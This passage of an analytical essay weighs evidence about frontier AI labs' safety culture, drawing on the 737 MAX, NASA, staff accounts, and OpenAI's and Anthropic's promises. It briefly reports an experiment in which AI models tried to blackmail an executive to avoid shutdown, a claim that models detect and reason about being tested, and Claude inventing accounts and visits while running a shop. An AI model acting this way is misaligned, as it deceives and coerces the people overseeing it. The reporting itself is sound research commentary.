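Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient airliner from Airbus. The plane's larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

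*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and very poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The engineers assumed that pilots would react quickly if MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, malfunctioned. But a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. The committee also found that production pressure had jeopardised safety. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, senior managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

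Boeing is only partly a case of sincere people going wrong. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the committee's five main themes, alongside production pressure and faulty assumptions. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them the following year. But an engineer could have misjudged how pilots would react without being dishonest, and concealment makes such mistakes harder for others to catch.

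The crashes are also evidence against relying on formal approval. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

### Other ways that good intentions weaken

People can become attached to the means of achieving a goal and lose sight of the goal. During Columbia's flight, managers cancelled the engineers' first request for pictures and apologised to the Defense Department because the engineers had not used the proper channels. Those channels existed partly to get safety information to the right people, but the managers ended up enforcing them against people who had such information.

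Sincere people also tend to believe what suits them. In an experiment that Linda Babcock and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of participants tried to settle a lawsuit about a road accident. When participants learned which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. Both groups read the same evidence, but knowing their side beforehand seems to have biased how they understood it. Lab staff who own shares in their employer likewise know which result would benefit them before they read any safety test.

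Growth can dilute the values of an organisation's founders. If a lab of 200 people doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, after three years only one employee in eight will have been there at the start. Many former Boeing employees say something like this happened faster when the company merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and that finance-minded executives gained influence over engineers. This is fairly weak evidence about the effect of growth, because competition from Airbus was increasing at the same time.

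Finally, people who object to an organisation's direction are more likely to leave, as some have left AI labs, and those who remain may then hear fewer objections. In a 1998 study of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations, Benjamin Schneider and colleagues reported that managers within an organisation resembled one another in personality more than chance would predict. Either hiring or departures could produce this pattern, but either way, a visitor who hears the same view from ten employees should not count it as ten independent opinions.

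### Organisations that stay safe

Some organisations avoid drifting into unsafe practice. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Their examples included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Such organisations investigate near misses as failures, and in an emergency they let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

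On the carrier Carl Vinson, for example, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they held a ceremony to commend the seaman. The ceremony showed everyone on board that they could safely admit a mistake, even one that disrupted flights, and it is more informative than an officer's assurance that safety comes first.

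The US Navy made a lasting reform after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. It began to require documentary proof that work on systems that keep water out had met its standards, and it has not lost a submarine certified under that programme. Unlike the safety staff at NASA's centres, the people who enforce these requirements don't get their authority from the project they are checking.

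Researchers chose many of these organisations because they had good records, and others with similar habits may have had accidents anyway. The control of American nuclear weapons had an apparently excellent safety record, but in 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan described a long series of close calls. Carrier crews also repeat similar operations thousands of times and see their mistakes quickly. A frontier lab preparing a new kind of model has much less experience to learn from.

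### What staff surveys can show

Researchers can learn something useful from employees' attitudes by measuring safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much their organisation really values safety. They typically give everyone the same confidential questionnaire, with questions such as whether managers ignore safety rules when work falls behind.

In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues combined many studies of safety climate and accidents. Individual employees' perceptions of the climate correlated at only −.14 with accidents and injuries (a negative figure means that a better climate goes with fewer accidents). For perceptions averaged across a work group, the correlation was −.39. If climate and accident rates both followed a bell curve, a group in the better half for climate would have about a 63 percent chance of being in the safer half for accidents, a likelihood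 ratio of 1.7. The same calculation for individuals gives a ratio of about 1.2. Averaging many people's answers seems to turn weak evidence into moderately useful evidence.

Some of that correlation may arise because employees think worse of their employer's attitude to safety after seeing an accident. Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in 2010 that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted injuries. Of the aspects of climate, managers' perceived commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

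These studies also mostly count common injuries, such as falls, which may have different causes from a catastrophe. At BP's refinery in Texas City, managers took a declining injury rate as a sign that the whole plant was becoming safer. An explosion there killed 15 people in March 2005. A staff survey had given better warning two months earlier, when consultants who had questioned more than a thousand workers reported that they were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophic accident.

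Boeing had a similar warning in November 2016, from an internal survey of the employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A visitor having lunch with one of them, perhaps with a manager at the table, would probably not have heard this.

An outside body could survey a frontier lab's staff in the same way, asking whether they had seen someone shorten a safety test to meet a release date, or would expect to suffer for reporting it. The answers would be stronger evidence if nobody at the lab could identify who gave them, if most staff replied, and if the lab had agreed beforehand to publish the results. Even then, the survey would reveal only dangers that at least some staff had noticed; NASA's engineers, for example, might have given reassuring answers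 about O-rings in 1984.

### Hindsight

Drift is much easier to recognise after an accident, because investigators know which part failed and can search the records for earlier signs of trouble with it. They usually find some. In 1985 Boisjoly wrote a memo warning of "catastrophe" if NASA didn't fix the joints, which was chilling to read after the launch. But Vaughan found that NASA used the word as an official category for the effect of a part's failure, and that more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters.

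Vaughan's account is open to a similar objection. She studied the O-rings because they had destroyed a shuttle. NASA also classified many other faults as acceptable risks, and most never caused a disaster. The agency sometimes stopped flights for months to fix problems it considered more serious, so it was not growing steadily more careless about everything. To learn how dangerous accepting an anomaly is, researchers would need to follow all the accepted anomalies, including the harmless ones.

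Rasmussen observes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that employees can disrupt an organisation by following them exactly, as civil servants do when they "work to rule". Investigators will therefore find departures from the rules almost anywhere they look. Suppose that 95 percent of organisations heading for a disaster have come to tolerate some known fault, but that 80 percent of other organisations have too. Finding such a fault would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an outsider who finds one relaxed rule at a lab shouldn't conclude that it is drifting towards catastrophe.

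It would be more informative to learn that a lab had relaxed the same safety limit several times, each time after reaching it, without doing new research to justify the change. An outsider can look for this before anything goes wrong if the lab has written down its limits in advance.

### Whether AI companies have the necessary discipline

In 2023, people working on AI safety debated whether any AI company had the organisational discipline its plans required. Some labs hoped to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Even if the technical methods work, someone must decide at each step whether the next model is safe to run, and the company must be willing to stop for as long as the answer is unclear. On this argument, everyone with real power at the lab, including its leading engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main duties.

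Leaders who sincerely fear a catastrophe are necessary for safety but not sufficient. Precautions slow people down, so employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around them. The right moment to stop is hard to notice, especially when noticing it would mean abandoning a major plan. A pause leaves hundreds of people without clear work and worried about their jobs, and the best researchers can leave for a less cautious rival. Fixing mistakes only after they happen would be dangerous if a single mistake could be a catastrophe, even though people may reasonably trust a small, well-meaning company that works this way.

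Changing such habits also takes time. A group of five hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety incidents, but only after about eight years of effort. Some AI researchers expected extremely capable AI sooner than that. On this argument, labs should therefore make organisational discipline one of their top three priorities straight away, because anything lower will lose out to more urgent work.

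One objection is that putting safety discipline first is too much to ask of a company in a race. The top priority usually wins when priorities conflict, so ranking discipline third may be little better than ranking it tenth, but a start-up that ranks it first may never build anything important. Another objection is that companies rarely develop this discipline voluntarily. Banks and medical researchers have elaborate safety procedures largely because regulators can punish them, and AI companies might need the same pressure. The 737 MAX case shows that a regulator isn't enough if it depends too heavily on the company it regulates.

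Others think chip designers and makers of self-driving cars are a better model for AI labs than aircraft carriers, whose crews mostly repeat known tasks. Like AI labs, these companies build new things whose failures could cost billions. They often employ a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, to find as many important faults as possible before release. They may then release the product in stages, for instance by limiting a self-driving car to certain areas and weather until they have more evidence. An outsider can ask a lab how large its equivalent team is, whom it reports to, and when it last delayed a release.

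## First-hand accounts of people at AI labs

Most people who have an opinion about a frontier lab have never worked there or questioned its staff, so they rely on what new employees, former employees and visiting reporters have written. The value of these accounts as evidence depends on what the writer could see, what they stood to gain or lose by describing it, and how much the lab controlled what they published.

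### A recruit's chat with a co-founder

Before he joined Anthropic in late 2022, Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI. After lunch at Anthropic's office, a co-founder invited him for a casual chat about how to make AI go well. Vendrov found him smart, funny and urbane. When Vendrov remarked that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late, the co-founder leaned forward and told him he was wrong. He said that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that he spoke to them regularly, adding, "They trust me." Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment.

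The remark that persuaded Vendrov was a report of other people's impressions. He couldn't check it over lunch, and even if the officials did trust the co-founder, their trust would be weak evidence of how carefully Anthropic built its models. But he did learn something from the remark about the company's strategy. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that Anthropic's policy staff explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser.

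He learned much more from doing the job. Anthropic had told him that he could help set its strategy for deploying AI beneficially, but by November he found that others had already made most of the decisions. The company was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to pay for bigger models and more research. He also doubted that its approach to alignment would keep working as models became more capable. But his colleagues were brilliant and he couldn't win the arguments, so he suppressed his doubts.

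Some of his memories reflect well on the company. After it hired a sushi chef for an evening, a co-founder told staff that this had made him uncomfortable, because they weren't there to get rich, and that he would have preferred rice and beans.

Vendrov acknowledges that he was a junior employee for a few months, wrote down very little at the time, and gives the gist of conversations rather than exact words. He chose emotional moments partly because he remembers them best and partly because describing them doesn't breach the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. His memoir is therefore poor evidence about how safe Anthropic is in 2026, but better evidence that a pleasant recruitment process can leave an intelligent person with a mistaken idea of the job. Even there, a disappointed employee may remember a vague remark as a promise.

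### Why Carlsmith joined and Coxon left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, ten months after Carlsmith was due to start there. The two men agree about a lot. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon did not think the labs' safety work was fake, but thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under.

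Carlsmith and Coxon disagree mainly about what a worried person should do. Carlsmith feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one. He thinks a frontier lab can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger from its own models. He also expected to learn a great deal by working there. Coxon, who left the industry, objects that researchers who clearly see the hazards keep working because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

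A decision to join or leave a lab is weak evidence about the lab's safety, because it depends so much on what the person believes about rival labs and about their own usefulness. Carlsmith expected people to read too much into his move, and he published his reasons partly to show how limited his endorsement was.

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believed his own warning, but not that the warning was correct. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Someone who didn't believe the warning would probably have waited. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might have inclined him to criticise its competitor, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

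Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because he thinks companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He had little reason to invent the admission that he had seen no such compromise, since it made his story less dramatic. The admission also makes his resignation mostly evidence of how an informed person judged the future, rather than of misconduct he had witnessed.

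Readers could easily miss this distinction. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed his alarm to what he saw in three years at the lab, although he spent most of them at OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one. A visitor might well come away from meeting Hubinger with a high opinion of him, but his statement is a good reason not to extend that opinion to the company's prospects of solving the problem.

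### What reporters learn from a visit

The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose visited Anthropic in 2023 and found that dread dominated his conversations. He compared himself to a food writer at a trendy restaurant where "the kitchen staff wanted to talk about nothing but food poisoning" (quoted in Willison 2023). Staff who worry about the dangers of their work are probably more careful than staff who never think about them, but an independent inspection would be better evidence of a lab's safety.

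Roose's impression may not fit the later company. In November 2026, after Anthropic's record-breaking IPO, Roose and Newton (2026) looked back in *Machine Gods* on a time when fewer than 200 people worked in a cramped office, obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought.

In *What Is Claude?* (*The New Yorker*, February 2026), Gideon Lewis-Kraus describes visits to Anthropic that began the previous May. Eight of the company's ten floors were closed to outsiders, and someone chaperoned him even to the bathroom. Anthropic has good reasons for these precautions, since people sometimes wait outside the office with telephoto lenses, but the precautions also limit what a reporter can notice unprompted.

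Lewis-Kraus found Anthropic's staff, with very few exceptions, to be "people of integrity". An academic author replied that Anthropic had used pirated copies of books, including the author's own, and pointed to the $1.5 billion legal settlement that followed. Both claims could be true, since the people Lewis-Kraus met may have been honest with him while working for a company that treated writers badly. "Integrity" covers so many kinds of conduct that a reader can't tell which kinds he had a chance to observe.

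He also learned things that don't depend on his judgment of character. Anthropic had put its model Claude in charge of a small shop in the lunchroom, where it made payments to an account it had invented and claimed to have visited an office at the Simpsons' fictional address. Staff evidently let a reporter hear about embarrassing failures. But these failures were funny and harmless, so a much less open company might also have shared them.

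A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team made a more revealing remark about a published experiment in which AI models, placed in an invented company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The employee told Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real (quoted in Willison, 2026). This helps a reader interpret the results, though it doesn't make them false. An experimenter looking for a striking example will choose different conditions from one trying to estimate how often models behave badly in ordinary use.

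*The Anthropic Hive Mind* (2026), a blog post based on conversations with nearly 40 employees, calls everyone its author met "the best of the best of the best". The author also says the post consists of hunches and vibes. Even this many conversations may be good evidence of the staff's ability, but not of the lab's safety.

Outsiders don't always need to visit a company to see that it means what it says. Manthorpe, in *Notes on Anthropic*, argues that the company is unusual because it has actual beliefs about risk, geopolitics and other subjects. His example is that, while President Trump was visiting China, Anthropic published a paper arguing forcefully that the United States should stop China from competing with it in AI. This public act suggests that the company was sincere about China but leaves open whether its policy was wise. Wong (2026), in *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, emphasises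 different public conduct, in that the company warns loudly about AI's dangers but can't quite bring itself to slow down.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The engineer Calvin French-Owen left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, during which, he reported, the company roughly tripled in size to more than 3,000 people. He wrote that everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing. He thought the company took safety more seriously than its critics supposed, but that most of its safety work concerned practical dangers such as abuse and self-harm, rather than AI that seeks power. His description of the safety work is more useful than his praise, because it helps someone worried about a loss of human control judge how much of that work might be relevant.

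Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI, so he saw that work closely. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The writer Gwern records in *'Anthropic' directory* that Leike announced his move to Anthropic later that month. He was about to join a competitor, which gave him some reason to think badly of OpenAI. But a company can measure computing power, so OpenAI could have answered that complaint with figures if he was wrong.

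For a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including former employees. She found a company that was much more secretive and competitive than its public image suggested. She might have learned less if she had spoken only to current staff.

People at Google DeepMind seem to have published fewer accounts of this kind. Mills notes that researchers have resigned from Google over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. In June 2024, one current and one former DeepMind employee joined eleven current and former OpenAI employees in an open letter asking labs to let staff raise concerns about risk publicly. The current DeepMind employee, Neel Nanda, said he had no particular complaint about his employer and was supporting a general right to speak. His signature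 was therefore not evidence that DeepMind was unsafe, although people who saw only the list of names might have thought it was.

### The case for relying on acquaintance

Rules cannot settle every decision a lab will face. Anthropic is incorporated under a law that gives its board wide discretion in balancing profit against the public good, so much depends on who the board members are. Formal powers can also fail when someone tries to use them. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Someone who knew Altman and his staff well might have predicted this better than someone who had read only the company's legal documents.

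Close acquaintances may also have seen how leaders behave when no visitor is present. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation that Anthropic published, one co-founder says he has known many of the others for more than a decade. Some had sat side by side at Google, and they later worked together at OpenAI. A technically expert friend can judge whether a leader understands the problem, hear doubts that the leader wouldn't express in public, and notice whether private explanations match public ones. On this argument, ignoring such knowledge would discard some of the best evidence about how a lab will behave in situations that no rule covers.

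In an online exchange, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, rated Anthropic the best governed and managed of the companies trying to build AI that matches people in all areas. He based this rating on his opinion of Amodei and other executives, which rested partly on connections and private knowledge, and not on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that can appoint most of Anthropic's board. He added that being the best governed such company was not a very high bar.

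Greenblatt's judgment deserves more weight than a visitor's because he knows the field and doesn't simply admire the company. In the same exchange, he said that people had at times "somewhat willfully" misled the public, and perhaps more strongly Anthropic's own employees, about the company's safety policy. He did not consider this a severe violation, but someone merely charmed by the executives would probably not have mentioned it.

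But others can't examine private knowledge. Readers learn that Greenblatt knows something favourable but not what it is, so they can't tell whether it concerns the executives' honesty, their competence or their willingness to give up profit. They also can't resolve a disagreement between two people who both claim to know a leader well. While at Anthropic, Vendrov spoke to a man who said he was well acquainted with the co-founder from the lunchtime chat and didn't trust him at all. Vendrov reports no reason. In either case, describing an incident would have helped, because readers could have asked someone else who was there.

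An Anthropic employee who replied to Greenblatt agreed with him that the current leaders could be trusted, but drew a different conclusion. He thought it extremely important to have a legally and practically binding mechanism to stop the company from gradually coming to favour shareholders as years pass, financial stakes rise and leaders change. He was more confident than Greenblatt that the trust provides one.

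Strong personal trust may even weaken such a mechanism. Greenblatt suggested that Amodei could reassure him by telling staff that he would not manoeuvre aggressively against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they shouldn't help undermine the board's power. Greenblatt's reason was that employees' loyalty is a major source of Amodei's influence. If staff admire a leader enough to leave with them, a visitor who finds that everyone admires the leader also has reason to worry about whether anyone could dismiss them.

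The same employee had written down, before he joined or as issues arose, some things that would lead him to quit, including losing confidence in the leaders' integrity, a severe or wilful violation of the safety policy, and abolition of the trust without a good replacement. Writing them down is a sensible precaution against gradually accepting more and more. But a critic replied that if a later revision of the safety policy didn't count as a violation, it was hard to see what would. Outsiders can learn more from a commitment to quit if it names an event that they and the employee would both recognise.

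### Whether staff would notice a deception

Some people think Anthropic's leaders could not keep pretending to care about safety, because so many of their staff would notice. The company's founders had left OpenAI, and Anthropic later hired others who had quit OpenAI in protest. Such people have already given up good jobs over a lab's conduct. If Amodei and his colleagues were secretly pursuing profit while telling staff that every decision served the mission, some of these employees would probably find out and leave.

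This is a good argument against a large, coordinated deception, but a weaker one against a deception that needs only a few people, because staff in a big company see only part of what happens. Vendrov describes Anthropic as having many silos and secrets, and says he has very little idea what was happening there overall. Leaders also have information that employees lack, which helps them give persuasive explanations for decisions that look bad from outside.

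The person who made the argument about protest-quitters didn't take it as proof that all was well. They thought it much more plausible that leaders were acting in good faith but harming the mission through biased beliefs, or by reporting selectively without feeling they were deceiving anyone. Less committed employees might also act without enough supervision, and important tasks might get dropped in a complicated organisation. None of these problems requires anyone to keep a secret, so they would give people who hate dishonesty much less reason to quit.

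Some invented numbers illustrate how the absence of accusations should affect these possibilities. Suppose an observer starts by giving a 50 percent chance that a lab's leaders are honest and their decisions sound, a 10 percent chance that they are deceiving their staff, and a 40 percent chance that they are honest but making serious mistakes. Suppose also that the chances of a year passing without any employee publicly accusing them of deception are as follows:

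| Situation | Chance before | Chance of no accusation | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and sound | 50% | 90% | 57% |
| Deceiving staff | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Honest but seriously mistaken | 40% | 80% | 41% |

In this example, a year without accusations nearly rules out deception but barely changes the chance of serious, honest mistakes. The observer should become a little more confident in the lab, mainly because deception, which was already one of the less likely dangers, is now even less likely.

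Vendrov gives a harsher account of how good faith could go wrong. He thinks Anthropic takes actions that increase its power as long as they don't make it look like the bad guys. In his view, its staff want to seem good to themselves, to each other and to history, and the company has made serious sacrifices for this. He doesn't accuse them of faking, and he thinks many of them wholeheartedly pursue the good. But he thinks a large organisation can coordinate only around a shared idea of what looks good, not around what is actually good.

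His theory would be hard to refute. If Anthropic makes a sacrifice, he can say it did so to maintain its self-image, and if it doesn't, he can say it preferred power. The company would employ the same admirable people whether or not he is right, so meeting them can't settle the question. A decision that clearly reduced the danger but made Anthropic look bad to the people its staff admire would be evidence against his theory.

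### What filters the accounts

Hiring and departures filter staff before anyone writes about them, as in other organisations. At Anthropic, a shared source of ideas may also make staff views more alike. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* account of how Amodei leads through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Carlsmith worried that a lab might be an echo chamber that would change his views, but he took some comfort from having published many of them before he joined.

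Pledging equity to charity reduces an employee's personal gain but doesn't fully remove the bias that equity creates, because someone who plans to fund good causes with the money still wants the shares to be valuable. Anthropic's recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two-thirds of his equity, as all the co-founders had done, and he wasn't sure whether the job depended on it. The Anthropic employee who listed his reasons for quitting seems to have recognized that pledged money could still bias him, because he resolved not to count either his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

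Legal agreements can stop people from criticising a lab after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI apologised and released former employees from the terms. Before then, an outsider who noticed how few former employees criticised OpenAI might have counted that in its favour.

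Piper learned this from documents and people who had left. She also visited Anthropic in October 2026, and Mowshowitz discusses that visit. A reporter could spend weeks on such a visit without staff mentioning the terms of their contracts, so it makes sense to ask for those terms directly.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though it did not tie them to vested equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that they had been standard in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against former employees who wanted to raise safety concerns.

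Employers also control what current staff publish. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to write about his own work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He agreed to these terms in advance and said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if they kept him from writing what he wanted. He also keeps the press office informally updated on what he plans to write about AI, and he showed it his essay about joining before he published it. The press office evidently tolerated a good deal of criticism, since the essay is highly critical of the industry, but readers can't know whether he would have written something different without the press office's involvement. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind research papers on generative AI had to wait six months for publication.

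Fear of an employer's reaction may also explain why all four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter did so anonymously, while the five OpenAI signatories who gave their names had left the company.

People who worry about AI risk have often worked, studied or lived with the lab staff they are judging. When Carlsmith defends joining a lab to work on safety, he mentions Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher as people he knows who seem to be doing good there. Such friendships give critics better information but make harsh public criticism more unpleasant, so a mild complaint from a friend may reflect a more serious concern than the same words from a stranger.

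### Which details deserve most weight

Statements that damage the speaker's own side are stronger evidence than praise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a head of alignment whose lab has a good plan for superintelligence would publicly deny having one 2 percent of the time, perhaps out of modesty, while one whose lab has no plan would admit it 20 percent of the time. A statement that the lab has no plan would then have a likelihood ratio of 10. If the same two people would express confidence in their colleagues 90 and 80 percent of the time, respectively, that remark would have a ratio of only about 1.1.

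The strength of Hubinger's statement as evidence depends on how much he stood to lose by making it. Talk of extinction doesn't clearly go against Anthropic's interests, since the company has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously, and some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the power of their products. Coxon felt the need to insist that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". The admission that Anthropic has no plan is harder to explain as marketing, because it casts doubt on the company's ability to do what it was founded to do.

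Specific incidents are also more useful than general verdicts. A colleague could confirm or dispute Leike's complaint about computing power, or Vendrov's account of finding that others had already made the decisions. Coxon told Mills that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, and he called this a daily part of working with them. Labs and outside testers can look for the same behaviour and publish how often they find it, so readers don't need to decide whether he seems honest.

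## What AI labs promised and what they did

Anyone can compare a lab's written promises with its later conduct without meeting the staff or judging whether they seem honest. The comparison can be hard because labs word many promises loosely, leaders make others in private, and a company sometimes has a good reason to change its mind. But people who disagree about a written promise can at least refer to the same text.

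### OpenAI's charter and its safety team

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project with similar values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

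OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. It gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of being close. OpenAI has gone on competing with every rival. It would be hard for outsiders to prove that this breaks the promise, because they can check very little and OpenAI decides which rivals are careful and how close they are.

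In July 2023 OpenAI made a much more precise promise. It said that over four years it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI could in theory have supplied most of the computing power in later years, but dissolving the team ruled that out.

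OpenAI also moved away from its nonprofit origins in stages. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their investment. In December 2024 it proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. That October it completed a restructuring that removed the cap and left the nonprofit with about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. Since OpenAI changed course only after those talks, its decision is better evidence of the officials' influence than of its loyalty to its founding purpose.

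### What the staff letter showed

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, but gave no examples. Within days, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate him. They accused the board of incompetence and said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed the letter.

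More than 700 people who worked for Altman signed the letter, but they were in no position to judge whether he had been candid with the board. The directors hadn't told staff what he was supposed to have concealed, and few of the signatories had ever seen him deal with the board. They also had other reasons to sign. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Many probably also believed that saving the company was best for its mission. People with these motives would have signed whether or not Altman had been candid, so the letter's likelihood ratio for his candour was close to 1.

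The OpenAI staff's letter was weak evidence of safety. None of their demands concerned how carefully OpenAI built its models, and they were threatening to continue the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. The letter was strong evidence about power, however, because it showed that the board could not enforce its most important decision, the firing of Sam Altman.

OpenAI later hired a law firm to review Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the review but not the full report. According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust rather than worries about product safety, and his conduct had not required his removal. Two months later Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate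 information about OpenAI's safety processes.

### What emerged from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026. By then, it had made public much private material about how OpenAI's leaders treated one another.

In sworn testimony before the trial, Sutskever said he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged that much of his evidence came secondhand from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go before the company's internal safety board.

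Sutskever and Murati both now run competing AI companies, which gives them some reason to think badly of Altman. But Murati's account is more useful than a general verdict on his character because it concerns a specific statement about one safety check, and the lawyers Altman had cited could confirm or contradict it.

Musk's lawyers also obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2017 he wrote that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and then started a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI said the lawyers had taken his entries out of context. The journal at least shows that one founder saw the problem at the time.

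In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. OpenAI won the case, but the jury did not decide whether the company's leaders had been honest.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and didn't deserve to be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei was also a reason. The founders had worked closely with the people they were judging, and the later testimony gives their view some support.

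People soon had to make the same kind of judgment about Anthropic. In March 2023 the company said it had trained the first version of Claude a year earlier but had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It also said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. This was a cautious statement of intent, and it didn't rule out releasing the world's best model.

Some people who talked to Amodei understood him to have gone further. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. The writer Gwern discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in October 2022. He got the impression that Anthropic would build leading models for research but sell access only to its second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to raise the standard first. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which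 it said advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a general priority for a while but never an explicit policy.

Amodei's listeners may have mistaken a plan for a promise. He may also have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, been deliberately vague, or misled them or himself. Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI makes it more plausible that he said something of the kind. In her account, Amodei argued in 2019 that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately.

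One participant in this debate pointed out that outsiders need to know how to interpret what Amodei says and don't need to settle how good a person he is. If intelligent people with money at stake can leave a conversation reassured about something he never quite promised, others should trust their own reassurance less. Moskovitz could have protected himself by asking Amodei to confirm the policy by email.

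### The change to Anthropic's safety framework

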